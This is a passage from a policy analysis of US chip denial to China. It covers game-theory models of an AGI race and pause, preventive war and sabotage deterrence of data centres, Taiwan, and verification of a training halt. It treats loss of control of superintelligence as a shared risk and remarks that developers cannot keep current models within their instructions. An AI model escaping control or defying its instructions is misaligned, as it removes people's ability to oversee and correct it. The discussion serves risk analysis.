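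A reader of the post also objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to let them live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who valued winning that highly might not want a pause unless the risk were near 50%. The post's author replied that most officials do not think about extending their lives when they make these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that fear of catastrophe will not stop a country from deploying AGI, however costly the catastrophe would be. It compares AGI with a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons. The attacker gains V if the strike works, suffers damage D from retaliation if it fails, and pays I to attack in either case. The strike is worthwhile only if:

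V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

The more damage retaliation would do, the more a country must stand to gain before it attacks. In the paper's model of AGI, the country that comes second cannot retaliate. A country also faces the same risk of a global catastrophe whether it builds AGI or waits, so that risk does not affect its choice.

This reasoning is sound for a government certain that its rival will soon build something equally dangerous. But it excludes the possibility that one country's restraint could encourage the other's. A government with the same certainty would also race in a trust dilemma, because it would set q at zero. The paper therefore explains why countries might stay in a race, but not why they could never agree to avoid one.

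### Why the expected date of AGI matters

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, model the race without assuming either kind of game. Two identical countries choose at the same moment between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. Only one can build it first. The winner gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from using the winner's technology.

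If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one speeds up, the cautious country's chance falls to x. When either speeds up, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up while its rival stays cautious. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain is then 24, and a country's payoffs are:

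| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay cautious | 60 | 60 |
| It speeds up alone | 74 | 44 |
| It stays cautious alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both speed up | 50 | 20 |

With a shared loss of 10, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared loss of 40, each country prefers to stay cautious only if it is at least 60% confident that the other will too. A mutual race is stable in both cases. Both countries suffer the full loss as soon as either speeds up, so a country that stays cautious while the other races reduces its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

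Timelines matter once the countries can choose again and again. Abraham and colleagues extend the game over many rounds, with a probability p that nobody builds AGI in a given round. Until somebody does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If each must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual caution is stable when:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < extra earnings per round from caution

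The extra earnings are what a country makes by staying cautious minus what it would make by speeding up alone. With the shared cost of 10, the part in square brackets is 14. If caution earned a country 2 more per round, mutual caution would be stable only if the chance of AGI in each round were below 12.5%. A government that expects AGI soon cares less about these earnings and more about winning.

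In practice, a country that sped up would probably earn more before AGI arrives, because better AI products sell. The threat of retaliation could still make caution stable, though a distant date for AGI would not be enough by itself. Suppose each country earns 6 per round when both are cautious, 4 when both race and 8 when it races alone, and each will race permanently once the other has raced. With a shared cost of 10, caution is then stable as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below about 43%.

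A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Slow detection therefore does the same harm as short timelines, because both give a country that cheats a better chance of winning before its rival retaliates.

Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In this model, repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding powerful new weapons. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers to both countries that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment. In both RAND papers, then, cooperation depends heavily on fear of a shared disaster.

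### Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model are identical, so it cannot show what happens when chip denial puts one of them further ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an older model that can, because it has several teams that differ in capability. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that the AI turns out well equals the winner's level of safety.

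A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which also runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as disaster. If every team knows how capable the others are, then:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A leader that is 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If its lead doubles, the risk falls to 40%. This formally supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei's claim that a country further ahead can be more careful. But halving enmity would reduce the risk just as much, and if chip denial doubled both the lead and the enmity, the risk would stay at 70%.

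In this model, enmity measures how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster. A government that comes to fear disaster more therefore has less enmity, even if it likes its rival no better. This makes the quality of evidence about AI risk as important as diplomacy.

The number of teams also matters, as does what they know about one another. If the most capable team possible has an advantage twice as large as a team could gain by abandoning all safety, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

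| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, which supports using chip controls to keep some developers out. More surprisingly, information can also add to the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind will give up safety to stay in front, a risk it has less reason to take if it doesn't know where the teams stand. Published rankings of American and Chinese models could therefore do some harm, though Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need.

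In the model, the teams cannot agree to stop. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, so the country behind has no important decision to make. But whether chip denial makes a mutual pause harder depends largely on that country.

### How the gap affects both countries

Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers, give the country behind a real choice. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and the result depends on:

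- **The capability gap (Δ)**, which is 0 at parity.
- **The winner's advantage (W)**, from 0 if the loser is no worse off than the winner to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of lost control (C)**. A safe victory is worth 1, so a C of 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)**, or how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater it is, the less a lead helps.
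- **Safety (s)**, the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. When both countries choose the same strategy, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races against one that pauses gets a boost of k = (1 − s) ÷ σ because it saves the time that safety takes.

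Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both countries choose the same strategy. A country answers a pause with a pause if:

C ≥ (W ÷ (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−k)) × R − 1

It pauses even while its rival races if:

C ≥ (sW ÷ (1 − s)) × (e^k − 1) × R − 1

A country with a strong rival must fear losing control more before it will pause, because R is larger. Depending on which thresholds C exceeds, there are four possible situations:

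- In "safe harmony", both countries pause.
- In "trust", a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- In "preemption", both race.
- In "subversion", the leader pauses but the country behind races to overtake it.

Suppose that the winner takes everything (W = 1) and that uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). The thresholds for C are then:

| | Either country at parity | Leader, gap of 0.2 | Country behind, gap of 0.2 |
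|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a pause with a pause | above 1.6 | always | above 3.6 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | above 8.9 | above 1.4 | above 16.4 |

A gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause. The leader has little to gain by racing, so even a small fear of losing control is enough to make it pause. The country behind has a 12% chance if both pause, but 38% if it races while the leader pauses, so it would have to fear losing control much more before it paused.

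### What the model implies for chip denial

Roussel and colleagues do not apply their model to chip controls. The results below are a new calculation from their formulas, which treats chip denial as a way to widen the gap:

| Gap | Leader's chance if both choose alike | Stable outcomes if C is 2 | Stable outcomes if C is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Mutual pause or mutual race | Mutual pause or mutual race |
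| 0.1 | 73% | Mutual race | Mutual pause |
| 0.2 | 88% | Leader pauses, other races | Mutual pause |

If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, chip denial rules out a mutual pause that was possible when the two countries were level. If it is five times as bad, chip denial makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome, because the leader is far enough ahead to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival is too afraid of losing control to take advantage. Once losing control is more than about 4.2 times as bad as winning is good, the country behind has no incentive to break a mutual pause, however wide the gap.

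When C is 2, a moderate gap is worse than a large one. At a gap of 0.1, the country behind will race even if the leader pauses, and the leader is not far enough ahead to pause alone, so both race and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. At a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses and the risk falls to about 6%, because a catastrophe then happens only if the country behind both wins and loses control of its AI. Weakly enforced chip controls that only slightly widen the gap could therefore be worse than either strict controls or none.

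Losing the chance of a mutual pause does harm only if the two countries would probably have agreed to one. At parity they might have raced anyway, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When C is 2, moving from parity to a gap of 0.2 raises that risk only if the chance of their agreeing to pause at parity was above 62%.

These results are sensitive to the assumed values. If technological uncertainty is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome at a gap of 0.2, even when C is 2. At parity, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 also lowers the threshold for answering a pause with a pause, from 1.6 to about 0.8.

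The meaning of a pause matters even more. In this model, a pause slows development and makes it safe, but one country still wins in the end, usually the leader, so the country behind is agreeing to a contest it will probably lose. A wider gap therefore makes China less willing to pause. In the earlier example, a wider gap increased China's gain from a halt because a halt was treated as equally good for both countries.

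Suppose instead that a pause froze the contest, that each country valued the freeze half as much as a safe victory, and that whichever country broke the pause was sure to win. Each would keep to the pause if C were above about 2.3, no matter how far behind it was, so chip denial would not affect whether China kept the agreement. If Washington wants to combine chip denial with a pause, it should therefore offer China something better than a slower version of a race China expects to lose.

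### What the models leave out

Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all risk. If countries that paused still faced a 5% risk of losing control, the threshold at parity for answering a pause with a pause would rise from about 1.6 to 2.0. A pause with no plan for safety research might leave the risk above 5%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates pauses of different lengths that include safety research. If both countries race, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month mutual pause lowers it to 27%. If the leader paused alone for longer than 12 months, its rival would overtake it. A mutual pause can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the risk to 7%.

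Those figures partly support both cases. A leader with a year to spare can remove much of the danger without an agreement, as advocates of denial claim, but it needs an agreement to remove most of the rest. Both conclusions hold only if the first country to build superintelligence ends the danger from the second. If the second country's rapid AI progress continues anyway, the 24-month mutual pause leaves the risk at 79%. A pause would then accomplish little unless it lasted until someone found a way to make both countries' systems safe.

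The formulas also assume that both countries assign C the same value. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the United States is ahead. If the United States puts C at 5 and China puts it at 2, the United States will pause and China will race. If the United States puts it at 1 and China at 5, a mutual pause is still possible, because the leader always pauses if the other country does. So when one country is far ahead, complacency in the country behind is a greater obstacle to a mutual pause than complacency in the leader.

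Each country must also judge what the other believes. China might fear losing control of AI enough to pause, but race because it thinks Washington doesn't share that fear. If so, Washington could change China's choice by showing that it took the danger seriously, even without giving Beijing new evidence about the danger.

The game is also played only once. As the RAND model shows, later rounds could help by allowing retaliation, but they matter less if AGI is likely to arrive in the first few. Roussel and colleagues suggest that countries might pause until the extra safety is no longer worth the growing risk that their rival gets there first. A pause that is stable today might then collapse as superintelligence gets closer.

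Neither government makes decisions as a single player. An American president has to think about the next election, and even if restraint were the United States' best reply to China, racing might still be OpenAI's best reply to Anthropic.

### Which beliefs would settle it?

A government's best reply depends mainly on how likely it thinks a loss of control is and how bad that would be compared with winning. It also depends on how much of the danger a pause would remove, how much a lone racer would gain and how likely the other country is to hold back. People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about racing because they differ on one of these other factors.

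Amodei is an example. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that he and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. If they also thought that losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, they should prefer a mutual pause to building alone. Amodei still opposes a halt because he doubts anyone could enforce it. Better evidence that China would comply might do more to change his mind than better evidence of the danger.

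Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because a government can sign a declaration without giving up much, and can regard catastrophe as terrible while still valuing victory almost as highly. Trump's hostility to efforts to slow AI suggests that he gives the danger much less weight.

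There is even less public evidence about Beijing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control in a recent speech, but says it is unclear what to make of the remark. Yet if the United States is well ahead, the Chinese estimate of that risk matters more for a pause than the American one.

Whether tighter chip controls help could also depend on Beijing's estimate of C. With the winner-takes-all figures above and a gap of 0.2, the controls would do most harm if Chinese leaders put C between about 1.6 and 3.6, because they would join a pause at parity but race from behind. If they put it lower, they would not pause even at parity, so the controls would not prevent a pause and might let the United States slow down alone. If they put it higher, they would join a pause even from behind. Before tightening the controls further, Washington should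 try to find out how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, and whether evidence from the accidents of 2026 could persuade them to fear it more.

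## Does denying chips make war more likely?

People who think the chip controls could lead to war fear at least three different things. China might attack American AI projects before it falls hopelessly behind. It might become more willing to fight over Taiwan, whose factories make the chips it can no longer buy. Or each government might answer the other's trade restrictions with harsher ones until the dispute became a military one. These fears depend on different facts, so someone could reasonably dismiss one and worry about another.

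### Striking before it is too late

In a preventive war, a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later, even if its rival has no plans to attack. Often the underlying problem is that nobody can enforce the rival's promises. American leaders might sincerely promise never to use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but if it gave them a decisive advantage, nobody could punish them for breaking that promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible when a country will not or cannot make such a promise credible.

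Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of the Anthropic co-founder's newsletter, quotes the four variables in their analysis:

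- the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including extreme demands once the rival is stronger

A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows how these interact. A country gains by attacking if:

p × h × s × L > K

Here p is the probability that the rival will gain a decisive advantage unless attacked, and h is the probability that it would use that advantage to dominate the attacker. An attack would prevent that domination with probability s. L is the loss from domination, and K is the expected loss from attacking, including retaliation.

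Suppose Chinese leaders put p at 50%, h at 50% and s at 40%. Let L be 100, and let an attack carry a 15% risk of a nuclear war as bad as domination, so that K is 15. The left side is then 10, which is less than K, so they do not attack. If chip denial raised p to 80%, the left side would be 16, and they would attack. A believable assurance that halved h would then reduce the left side from 16 to 8. Halving s by spreading AI development over many well-protected sites would have the same effect. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading it this way if AGI turns out to need enormous data centres.

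Denying China chips makes war more likely partly because the better the controls work, the less China can count on catching up. A country that can quickly copy its rival's AI has little reason to attack, because the rival's advantage will not last. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counts this among the reasons to expect China to hold back. But Delaney adds that a shortage of computing power might keep China behind even if it had the same models as the US.

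Burdette and Demelash also found that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. That makes the United States, the leader in late 2026, the more likely attacker. Denying China chips could make an American attack less likely by delaying a president's choice between accepting a Chinese AGI and bombing the data centres that would produce it. But it also makes an American monopoly more likely, and a president might go to war to keep that monopoly.

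The risk of war depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on the technology itself. According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack. Advocates of a pause face the same problem. They want Beijing to fear losing control of superintelligence, but if Beijing comes to believe superintelligence is possible, it may also start to fear that the United States will build one it can control.

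For now, relatively few influential people in China seem to hold that belief. Delaney thinks they are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would reduce the risk of preventive war, but it would also leave those policymakers careless about AI that escapes control.

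They give other reasons for doubt. Cyberattacks might not stop an AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union in 1969 both considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but neither did, even though China then had few or no nuclear weapons. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

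A war could also begin through miscalculation. Analysts can count planes and missiles, but AI capabilities are much harder to measure, so each country may overestimate its chances of winning. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker country might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI for fear of falling behind. They also say that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make leaders quick to launch in a crisis.

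Denial has mixed effects on this kind of uncertainty. A very large American lead would be hard to mistake, which might make both sides more realistic about who would win. But chips are one of the few parts of an AI programme that outsiders can count, and denial makes them harder to count by encouraging Chinese companies to buy from smugglers or from domestic factories whose output is hard to verify.

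### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the fear of a rival's superintelligence could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that seeks sole control of superintelligence, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that the threat already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that a government that understands this threat has less reason to race.

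*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes combining deterrence, economic and military competition, and non-proliferation. It favours chip controls mainly for non-proliferation, to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and rogue states. This is a narrower purpose than denying China chips to stay ahead of it. By the paper's reasoning, a country that used chip controls to secure a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage.

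Peter Wildeford and Delaney replied in April 2025 with a post entitled *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. In his later review, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% |
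| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage will slow AI substantially. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That would not always lead to war, because the United States might instead move its AI work underground. Still, anyone who accepts Delaney's figures should worry more about war than Burdette and Demelash's conclusion suggests.

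Many of the objections Delaney collects concern the difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but the United States could add chips and lengthen training runs so gradually that no single step would give China a clear occasion to act. China would also fear retaliation, and a Chinese attack might accomplish little if American companies could train models across many sites.

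Each of these points has an answer. Uncertainty can deter too, since Russia would probably fly into NATO airspace more often if it knew that nobody would shoot. China could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. Most AI computing power is now in a few vulnerable places.

The nuclear analogy has a deeper weakness. Mutual assured destruction works as long as nobody attacks, but under MAIM a country may have to attack in peacetime to enforce the rule. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr's later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers an alternative to threats of preventive war, in which the two countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient. *The AGI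 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies almost entirely on resilience. It proposes that the United States prepare for AI-enabled attacks however fast AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that assurances will fail. A country with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. An American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. This is a good argument against relying on promises alone, but a weaker one against limits that inspectors could check.

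Delaney considers a more unusual assurance, in which the United States could build AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked attempts to build a successor without the same rule. He suspects that Washington would not accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also have to believe that the rule would hold, which is hard when developers cannot keep today's models within their instructions.

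Even deterrence by sabotage needs some openness, since a country that cannot see its rival's projects may suspect the rival of secretly trying to pull far ahead. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, because it would stop rivals from seeing what the companies were doing. But advocates of denial need that security to protect the American lead from theft. Hiding the best American systems from Chinese spies would also hide any evidence that the United States was using its lead to work on safety.

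### China's stake in Taiwan's factories

Critics of chip denial argue that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it has no access to advanced AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of these chips, including Nvidia's. A war would probably stop its factories even if no missile hit them, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and materials. When Chinese companies could buy the chips freely, China would also have lost its supply.

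A war might even improve China's relative position. Under the rough formula that converts computing power into lead time, a United States with ten times China's computing power leads by about 20 months. If a war froze American computing power while Chinese factories quadrupled China's, the lead would shrink to about eight months. Chinese leaders would have a reason to destroy the factories that supply American chips if they expected AGI to settle the contest between the two countries, but the gain would not justify a war if they expected AI to be merely useful.

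Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A war there could also spread to AI projects elsewhere. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had started. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

However, China still has a stake in the factories despite the controls. The controls cover only the most advanced chips, and TSMC still makes phone processors and many other chips for Chinese customers, who provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Nearly every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company smuggles, buys under licence or rents abroad also comes from Taiwan. The gaps in American policy have therefore preserved some of China's interest in peace, and the November 2026 rule on renting chips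 would reduce that interest.

Losing access to advanced chips would be a small part of the harm from a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by about 17% in the first year and America's by about 7%. Chinese leaders would also have to consider whether their forces could cross the strait and hold the island, and whether the United States and Japan would fight. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949 but did not invade in the decades before TSMC became important, so access to chips cannot be the main reason for peace.

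Recent events suggest that conventional military disputes affect the risk of war more than chip denial does. Trump announced the sale of H200 chips to China on 8 December 2025. Three weeks later China held large military exercises around Taiwan, shortly after Washington approved a big arms sale to the island. One episode is weak evidence, but Beijing did not treat better access to chips as a reason to ease military pressure on Taiwan.

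The United States could reduce the remaining risk by making more advanced chips at home, because an attack on Taiwan would then do less to close the gap in AI. But the United States would also have less reason to defend the island, and if the Chinese government noticed, it might be more willing to invade.

### Economic retaliation

China has mostly answered American restrictions with restrictions of its own, and it has several times chosen minerals that American manufacturers find hard to replace:

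| Date | Chinese measure | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by Micron, an American company | The October 2022 chip controls |
| August 2023 | Required export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips | Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | New American chip controls the day before |
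| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | New American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Added more rare earths, and claimed control over some foreign goods containing them | An American rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies |

Rare earths are metals used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. The October 2025 measures were the most serious because they threatened factories in many countries. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. Within three weeks, he and Xi met in South Korea, and their governments agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year.

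This record does not suggest that economic retaliation leads steadily to war. The worst round ended in a truce, perhaps because both governments had seen how much they could hurt each other. Retaliation also gave Beijing a way to resist American controls without using force. The chip controls did not always cause the retaliation, since tariffs prompted the first restrictions on rare earths.

Beijing at first responded more mildly to the November 2026 rule on renting chips, promising only unspecified measures. A stronger response could follow in February 2027, when data centres that already serve Chinese companies will need licences.

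Critics of embargoes most fear a repeat of Japan in 1941. The United States cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan imported most of its oil from America, and its leaders knew that their navy would weaken as reserves ran down. They decided to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering.

China is not in that position, because its ships and aircraft work without Nvidia chips, it makes some AI chips itself, and it could not expect to capture TSMC's factories in working order. The comparison would be closer if AI became essential to fighting and Chinese leaders lost hope of making enough chips at home. Rare earths could put the United States in a similar position. If China cut them off for long enough to stop American missile production, some American officials might want to confront China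 before stocks ran out.

### What research on arms races can tell us

Political scientists have studied for decades whether arms races lead to war, with conflicting results. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of 28 serious disputes preceded by an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 disputes without one. Critics pointed out that he had counted the world wars many times by treating each pair of enemies as a separate case. Using a different method, Paul Diehl found in 1983 that only a quarter of disputes preceded by a mutual military build-up became wars, and that most wars did not follow such a build-up.

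Both men looked only at countries already in a dispute, so their data could not show whether arms races deter disputes from starting. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) looked at rival countries between 1816 and 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. Rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into military disputes and more likely to go to war. This is better evidence that arms races are dangerous, though it does not prove that they cause wars, because countries also build up their forces when they already expect to fight.

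The findings are a poor guide to chip denial. Researchers usually identify arms races by growth in military budgets or personnel, but private companies pay for most frontier AI. Many of the wars predate nuclear weapons, and later work by Susan Sample found the link between build-ups and war mainly before 1945. Most importantly, both countries arm in an arms race, whereas denial is one country's attempt to stop the other from arming. If denial succeeded without provoking the other country into a stronger effort, it would reduce the arms race. These studies are therefore much stronger evidence against racing than against denial.

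Research on shifts in power addresses the question more directly. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), which Burdette and Demelash cite, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the threat of preventive war can deter a country from seeking a large military advantage if its rival would see the attempt. War becomes more likely when the attempt is hard to see, because the weaker country may try it in secret and the stronger one may attack on a mistaken suspicion. For AI, this is another reason to let each country observe the other's largest data centres, with or without chip controls.

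### Would the alternatives be safer?

Denial might also prevent a war. Some scholars, following A.F.K. Organski, think war is most likely when a rising country catches up with the dominant one. By slowing China's military use of AI, the controls could postpone that moment or make Beijing less confident of winning a war over Taiwan. Aschenbrenner and Amodei hope that a clear lead over China would have this effect.

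The effect of chip denial on the risk of war depends on which shift in power Chinese leaders expect. If they expect to overtake the United States eventually, denial makes them wait longer, but waiting is still better for them than war. If they expect superintelligence to put them permanently at America's mercy, every month of delay makes waiting less attractive. The same chip controls could therefore deter China while AGI seems distant and provoke it once AGI seems near.

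Selling China all the chips it wants would remove some of the provocation but create other dangers. With both countries well equipped, the race might be closer, and each could become afraid as the other approached superintelligence. If the American government gave up its chip controls and later changed its mind, it would also have fewer peaceful ways to slow China and might turn to sabotage sooner.

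A pause could also fail dangerously. If one country discovered that the other had kept a secret project, it would have evidence of bad faith and reason to think that time was short, the conditions in which preventive war is most tempting. Some proposals for a halt, including the MIRI draft treaty, provide for disrupting a project outside the agreement. A government comparing denial with a pause should count the risk of war if the pause breaks down as well as if it lasts.

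### Evidence that would change the estimate

On present evidence, chip denial probably raises the risk of war only slightly over the next few years. Chinese leaders do not appear to think the United States is about to build superintelligence, they have responded only with trade measures, and their reasons for fighting or not fighting over Taiwan mostly predate the chip controls. The risk could rise quickly if AI began to improve itself rapidly and Chinese leaders could see it happening.

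The most useful evidence would be about what Chinese leaders believe. Speeches or military writings that described AGI as decisive, or listed American data centres as targets, would be a reason to raise the estimate. Even minor Chinese sabotage of an American AI project would also be a reason to raise it. If Chinese companies and officials kept concentrating on spreading cheap models, that would be a reason to lower it.

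Signs that China was preparing for war over Taiwan, such as unusual stockpiling of fuel and food, would matter whatever their cause. To attribute them to chip denial, analysts would need evidence that China's decisions changed when its access to chips changed. They could compare Chinese military activity around Taiwan after chip restrictions were eased in December 2025 with activity after they were tightened in November 2026, allowing for the effects of arms sales and Taiwanese politics.

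Washington's own plans deserve as much attention, because Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to attack to defend a monopoly. The case against chip denial would become much stronger if American officials began discussing strikes on Chinese data centres to preserve the lead that denial had created.

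## Could a halt to frontier training be verified?

A conditional pause is safe only if each country can tell in time when the other has broken it. Inspectors would have to learn where a country's AI chips are, what they are being used for and whether any are undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how inspectors might do this. It is a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with specialists.

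The paper divides the work into four checks:

- A company or government really did what it declared with its chips.
- What it declared is within the rules.
- It did nothing else on a large scale in the data centres it declared.
- It has no large data centres or scattered stocks of chips that it did not declare.

A verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a country that wants to cheat will exploit that one. If it can hide 10,000 chips in a tunnel, it has no need to fool the power meters in its declared data centres.

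### Why a halt is easier to check than a safety standard

A safety standard would allow training to continue as long as each model passed certain tests. Somebody would have to decide which test results showed that a model was safe enough to pass. Inspectors would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the company used. That might require access to the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

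A halt bans large training runs themselves, so inspectors do not have to judge the resulting models. In the strictest version, every AI chip is switched off and inspectors only have to confirm that it stays off. The MIRI draft treaty keeps this as a fallback for when inspectors cannot establish what a cluster of chips is doing, in which case its owner must switch it off.

Normally, though, the draft would let chips run existing models, and the same chips can train new ones. Inspectors can try to tell the two activities apart by how much data the chips exchange, since training usually requires far more. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether somebody is using an existing one for dangerous research.

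Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model has to produce huge numbers of answers during training. A developer could therefore disguise part of a training run as ordinary business.

### Six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and each could in principle carry out all four checks. The most precise layer would use the AI chips themselves. Some chips can already block unapproved software at startup and sign a record of what they ran. If nobody could delete or forge these records, inspectors could learn which model a company had trained, and with what code and data. Chips could also block forbidden work.

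This layer is a long way from ready, because chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel, and a government would have far more resources. Intel has reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Many flaws cannot be repaired once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

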